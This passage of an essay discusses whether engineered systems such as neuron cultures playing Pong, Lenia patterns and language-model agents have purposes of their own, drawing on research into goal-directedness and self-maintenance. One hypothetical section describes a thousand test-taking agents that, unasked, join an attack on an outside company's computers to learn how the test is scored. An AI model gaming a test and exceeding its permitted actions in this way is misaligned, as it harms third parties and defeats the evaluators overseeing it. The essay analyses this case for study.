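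Another experiment changed what happened after a miss. When the ball bounced and play continued, the cultures did not improve, although they still received signals about where the ball was. When four seconds of silence replaced the unpredictable stimulation, the cultures did better than those with no feedback but did not improve significantly over a session, so unpredictable feedback worked best. The learning did not clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each session.

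The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more argument than the results did. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use the word for the ability to feel, but a thermostat that learns when a family gets up would arguably meet the paper's definition. A reply by thirty researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre admired the work but called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* discusses the separate question of whether cultured neural tissue could have experiences. Longer rallies in Pong are not evidence that the tissue has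 experiences, since a computer can also learn to play the game.

DishBrain is a useful case because it had living material without a person's point of view. Some of the cultures consisted of living human neurons, which regulated their own condition and so had self-concern by Sims's definition. But the neurons brought none of the donor's purposes with them, and their survival did not depend on the game of Pong, since the researchers fed them whether or not the paddle hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues describe the behaviour as directed at an "externally defined" goal. This is more cautious than calling winning the culture's own aim, which it would be if living neurons were enough to make a system's aims its own.

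The researchers might still have used an aim that the culture already had, as a trainer who rewards a dog with food uses the dog's hunger. If neurons tend to avoid unpredictable input, that tendency might be their own, and hitting the ball would be a by-product. The tendency would be a purpose only if unpredictable input counted as a failure for the culture, and there is a simpler explanation. Kagan and colleagues suggest that regular stimulation may stabilise the connections between neurons while unpredictable stimulation disrupts them. Connections that lead to hits would then outlast those that lead to misses.

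Learning of this kind does not require living material. In the 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an electrical machine called the homeostat. Whenever one of its needles moved out of range, the machine changed its own connections at random until it found a stable arrangement. Ashby had set the range, just as the designers of DishBrain decided which events would be followed by disruption. Both systems organised themselves to meet a condition that their designers had built in.

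Later work has focused on how efficiently the cultures learn. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If neurons need less practice than a program, engineers may have good reason to use them, but learning faster does not make the outcome of the game matter more to the neurons.

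### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from very many examples to predict text. Engineers turn it into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a web browser, and running it repeatedly so that it can act, look at the result and decide what to do next. If asked to buy a cinema ticket, the agent might check the times, compare reviews and pay, without instructions for each step.

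Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describe agency as a profile of capacities instead of a single quantity. These capacities are representing one's surroundings, directing resources at goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all of this without outside control. They call the last capacity autonomy, and do not mean self-maintenance by it. A sponge larva ranks low in these capacities. It can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also ranks low, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a limited kind.

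Agents built on language models have a much higher profile, especially in planning. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of these agents' final goals, while the agents form the sub-goals. They add that the general idea of agency does not require this, since people and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans. They see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences, but they think something can be an agent without them, just as a company can pursue goals without a mind of its own.

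AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, developed new strategies without developing new goals. It became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself, and found moves that no human had taught it. Chai and Railton cite it as a case in which a program learned more as its designers put in less. But the rules of each game still defined winning, and AlphaZero could not have replaced that goal with another, such as playing beautifully.

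An agent's success at a task is a poor measure of how strongly it pursues a goal, because a skilful agent may do well with little effort and a weak one may fail after using everything it has. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in 2025. They gave language models tasks with simulated blocks, which involved measuring the blocks, working out which to combine and carrying out a plan. They also tested each of these abilities separately, to estimate how well a model could do if it made full use of them. The basic idea is

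goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

Suppose that random choices would produce a tower 10 centimetres high, and that a model's separate abilities should allow it to reach 30. If it builds a tower of 24 centimetres, it has achieved 14 of the 20 centimetres possible above chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. It might have fallen short because, for example, it took only one measurement when it could have averaged several.

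Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance, which suggests that the measure captures something other than skill. Prompts encouraging a model to try harder made only a moderate difference. These models are now old for the field, so little can be inferred from their scores about current agents, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

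Combining several abilities in one long task may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it would score low however strongly it pursued its goal. The measure covers only how fully a model pursues a goal that the experimenters supply, so a thermostat that used its whole heating capacity to reach the temperature on its dial would also score close to 1. The measure is therefore evidence about purpose in the sense of activity directed at an end, but not about whether the purpose originates in the system.

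One might look at what agents do together to find aims that nobody supplied. In a hypothetical case, a thousand agents are taking a test and can message one another. Most of them join an attack that nobody requested on an outside company's computers, mainly to find out how the test is scored.

Even if the attack were new, it might serve an aim the agents already had. Suppose a group of students break into an office to find out how the examiners award marks. No teacher told them to, and perhaps no student thought of it alone, but the plan makes sense only because they have an exam to pass. The agents' interest in the scoring could likewise follow from their task, because knowing how it is scored would help them do well. It could also come from their training. Developers often train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent might still have a general tendency to seek high scores when it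 is tested.

These explanations make different predictions. An aim that followed from the task should disappear when the task ends or when somebody tells the agents how the scoring works. An aim that came from training might reappear in unrelated tasks. If agents kept pursuing a shared aim after it stopped serving either the task or their training, there would be a better case for calling it their own, just as the violinist's wish to play counts as hers because it continued after her father lost interest.

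Communication between the agents would matter even if their aim came from elsewhere. Chai and Railton point out that interactions between agents can produce effects that are absent when researchers test each agent alone. The agents could use messages to spread the plan and divide the work without a leader, as needles on the ground coordinate ants. But some agents did not join the attack, so it would be wrong to call it the aim of the whole group. The attack would also be a poor example of purposes arising from parts that have none, because each agent was already working towards a goal.

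### Maintaining oneself and choosing what to do

The abilities that theorists of purpose care about are spread unevenly across these systems.

| System | Self-organisation | Self-maintenance | Forming and revising aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ants | A barrier forms without a plan | The ants rebuild the barrier, but do not depend on it | None |
| Patterns in Lenia | A moving body forms and recovers its shape | Yes, within the simulation | None |
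| Cultured neurons | Activity adjusts to feedback | Each cell maintains itself if researchers feed it | Responses change, but the aim comes from the game |
| Language-model agents | Training shapes the model, and groups can coordinate themselves | Almost none, since people supply power and repairs | Agents form sub-goals, and people supply most final goals |

The engineered systems that do most to maintain themselves are the worst at forming aims, while language-model agents form aims well but do little to maintain themselves. A Lenia pattern rebuilds its whole body as it moves but cannot adopt a plan. A language-model agent can make and abandon a dozen plans in an afternoon, but none of those plans has to include keeping its computer running. The pattern is closer to having purposes of its own if such purposes require self-maintenance, and the agent is closer if they require the ability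 to set and reconsider goals.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) base agency on self-maintenance. They distinguish structural self-organisation, in which patterns form under external constraints, from teleological self-organisation, in which a system generates the constraints itself. A language model has much of the organisation they look for, because it compresses its input into internal states that guide what it does next. They still classify it as structural because people chose the objective that shaped it. A bacterium meets their minimum for agency because its organisation serves to keep its own metabolism going.

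One of their examples weakens the contrast. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* turns down the genes it uses for respiration, which prepares it for the shortage of oxygen that usually follows. When an experiment reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as a sign that the constraint belongs to the organism. But the change happened in a population over generations, not within a single bacterium. A language model also changes when its developers retrain it under new conditions. The difference is that the bacteria's new response helped them survive and reproduce, whereas the retrained model meets a standard its developers chose. The example therefore supports self-maintenance or natural selection as the source of a purpose, but not the ability to revise one.

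Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, put more weight on revision. They start by defining intelligence as having a fixed goal and variable means of achieving it, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. Tadpoles meet this definition. When researchers moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail, it could still learn to respond to light, although the eyes had no direct connection to its brain. Pezzulo and Levin think living things can also set themselves new goals, and that this lets them take on problems their ancestors never faced.

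Language-model agents already do well by James's definition, because they are best at varying the means to an end. Evidence of new final goals is harder to collect, because almost any new goal can be redescribed as a means to an old one. The woman who planned to visit her brother in Lisbon might cancel the trip to look after a sick friend, and a sceptic could say that both plans served an older wish to care for people. Still, she gave up one aim because of something else she cared about, without anyone changing her instructions. Researchers could likewise check whether an agent ever drops a final goal because of its other goals when neither its users nor its training has specified which should come first.
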